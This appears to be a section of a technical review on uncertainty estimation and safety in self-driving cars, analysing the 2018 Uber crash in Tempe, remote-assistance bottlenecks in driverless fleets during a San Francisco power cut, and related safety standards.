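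They also removed one kind of movement at a time from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and tested whether the score could detect the missing movement. The AUC was 0.70 for left turns, 0.71 for right turns and 0.79 for fast driving, compared with 0.55, 0.61 and 0.71 for the best competing method. In a simulator, the score gave better warning of collisions one second ahead than other self-supervised scores. One second is enough time for a car to begin braking, but not for a passenger to take over.

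Computing time matters because a car at 45 mph travels 2 metres in every tenth of a second of delay, and a group of five networks needs roughly five times the computation of one. Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, trained a single network to reproduce both the predictions and the uncertainty of a group. On street and indoor scenes, its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as the group's, with about a tenth of the computation. Because the single network learns from the group, it will probably also learn to be confident where every member is confidently wrong.

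### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian.

Becic reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

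| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
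| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions.

The positions the software discarded were the best evidence of what the woman was doing. A single position is compatible with standing still, riding along the lane or walking across it. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved nearly 8 metres sideways in 5.6 seconds, and only walking across the lane explains that movement. In few-shot learning terms, the software kept emptying its context set and then relied on its prior, which was wrong. A learner that kept some probability on each class could have kept the earlier positions when the classification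 changed.

The prior was also incomplete, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still use their observed movement to predict a crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Keeping their past positions when the classification changed might therefore have made up for the missing goal.

In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) cites this crash and argues that such catastrophes could have been avoided if the systems had assigned high uncertainty to their wrong predictions and then raised an alarm or returned control to the driver. He also suggests that a car should rely less on cameras at night and more on active sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In Tempe, however, lidar produced every classification in the table after the first.

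The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, but the software was not designed to drive more cautiously in response. It would hand back control if a sensor failed or the car left its mapped area, but no sensor failed and the car was on its planned route.

An earlier response could have prevented the collision. The car was about 50 metres from the woman when the classification changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within its normal braking limits.

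The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Becic explains that Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

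Braking when the software first recognized the emergency would not have prevented the collision, but could have made it less severe. The software limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph at impact. With the higher limit Uber adopted afterwards, it would have been travelling at about 23 mph.

Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and kept an object's previous positions when its class changed. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the car would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied in detail. The new software also included other changes, so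 the result does not show how much keeping the previous positions helped.

### Causes beyond the software

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the collision.

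The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely used its in-car cameras to check whether operators were paying attention. It had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking during autonomous driving, because that system and Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing.

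The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, in front of an approaching car, and the NTSB thought drug use may have impaired her judgement. It still concluded that Uber should have expected people to cross there. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally encountering pedestrians crossing mid-block.

Given these findings, better uncertainty estimates might not have saved her on their own. The operator was not watching the road and might not have responded to a warning in time, and the software was designed to delay braking. The change most likely to have helped was making the car slow down automatically when its classification became unstable.

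### Requests that arrive together

Asking for help has a different weakness. The abstention rules described earlier assign each referral a fixed penalty, as though referrals did not affect one another. But cars in one fleet run the same software, so a situation unfamiliar to one is probably unfamiliar to all.

Suppose 500 driverless taxis each need help once every two hours of driving, and a remote worker takes one minute to answer. On average, about four workers are busy, so a staff of ten seems ample. Then an event makes each car need help after only ten minutes of driving. The ten workers can still answer only ten requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, so about 400 taxis are stopped in the road at any moment.

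A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights over a large part of the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis blocked some junctions. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and a sudden increase in requests delayed the answers. Each request was reasonable on its own. The cars had a suitable rule and needed only confirmation that it applied.

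Under Chow's rule, a car should ask for help less often when the penalty for asking is higher. If a long queue means the car will block a junction, and the penalty for a request rises from 1 to 10 while the penalty for an error stays at 20, the confidence threshold falls from 95% to 50%. Lowering the threshold is safe only if the car's confidence is accurate in the conditions that caused the queue, and developers have usually tested it least in those conditions. Pulling over before asking would reduce the penalty for waiting without requiring more trust in the model.

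Cars can also fail to stop when they should. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. American traffic law generally requires drivers to wait for these buses, even where they could safely overtake any other stationary bus. A car that followed only the rule for other buses would still act correctly around nearly every bus it met. If a fleet responded to the power cut by requesting help less often, it would have to avoid making these failures to stop more common.

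### What an incident can show about calibration

An investigation can trace how a particular error passed through a system and identify which safeguards failed to catch it. We know from the Tempe data that the software discarded previous positions and what it predicted as a result, neither of which a benchmark score would have revealed.

Measuring calibration requires many predictions with stated confidence, including those that turned out well. Becic's timeline lists classifications and paths but no probabilities. Even if the software had recorded a 2% chance that the woman would cross, her crossing could not prove that figure wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. We would need to know how often people crossed across all the cases where the software estimated a 2% chance.

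For the same reason, we cannot tell from the crash how reliable a warning based on changing classifications would have been. If classifications had changed like this on 1% of the 50,000 trips along the route, a car that braked each time would have made about 500 emergency stops, nearly all of them unnecessary. If they had done so only on the night of the crash, the warning would have caused no unnecessary stops. Recordings of uneventful trips could settle the question, but investigators mainly study crashes.

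The Waymo incidents have the same limitation. People notice stranded taxis, but they may not notice a car that wrongly proceeds through a dark junction without hitting anyone. Counting reported incidents would therefore overstate how common excessive caution is relative to excessive confidence. Comparing the two would require a company to publish how often its cars requested help, how often the help changed the car's decision, and how often the cars made a mistake without requesting help.

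### Standards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken. Developers who follow it look for situations that their design handles badly, including ones they have not yet thought of, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Tempe crash is a clear example of such a hazard, since the system reported no fault. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically but may need the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must stop safely, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. That is more than three times as long as the Tempe operator needed for her first takeover, but the car must be able to drive safely for those ten seconds in whatever situation led to the request.
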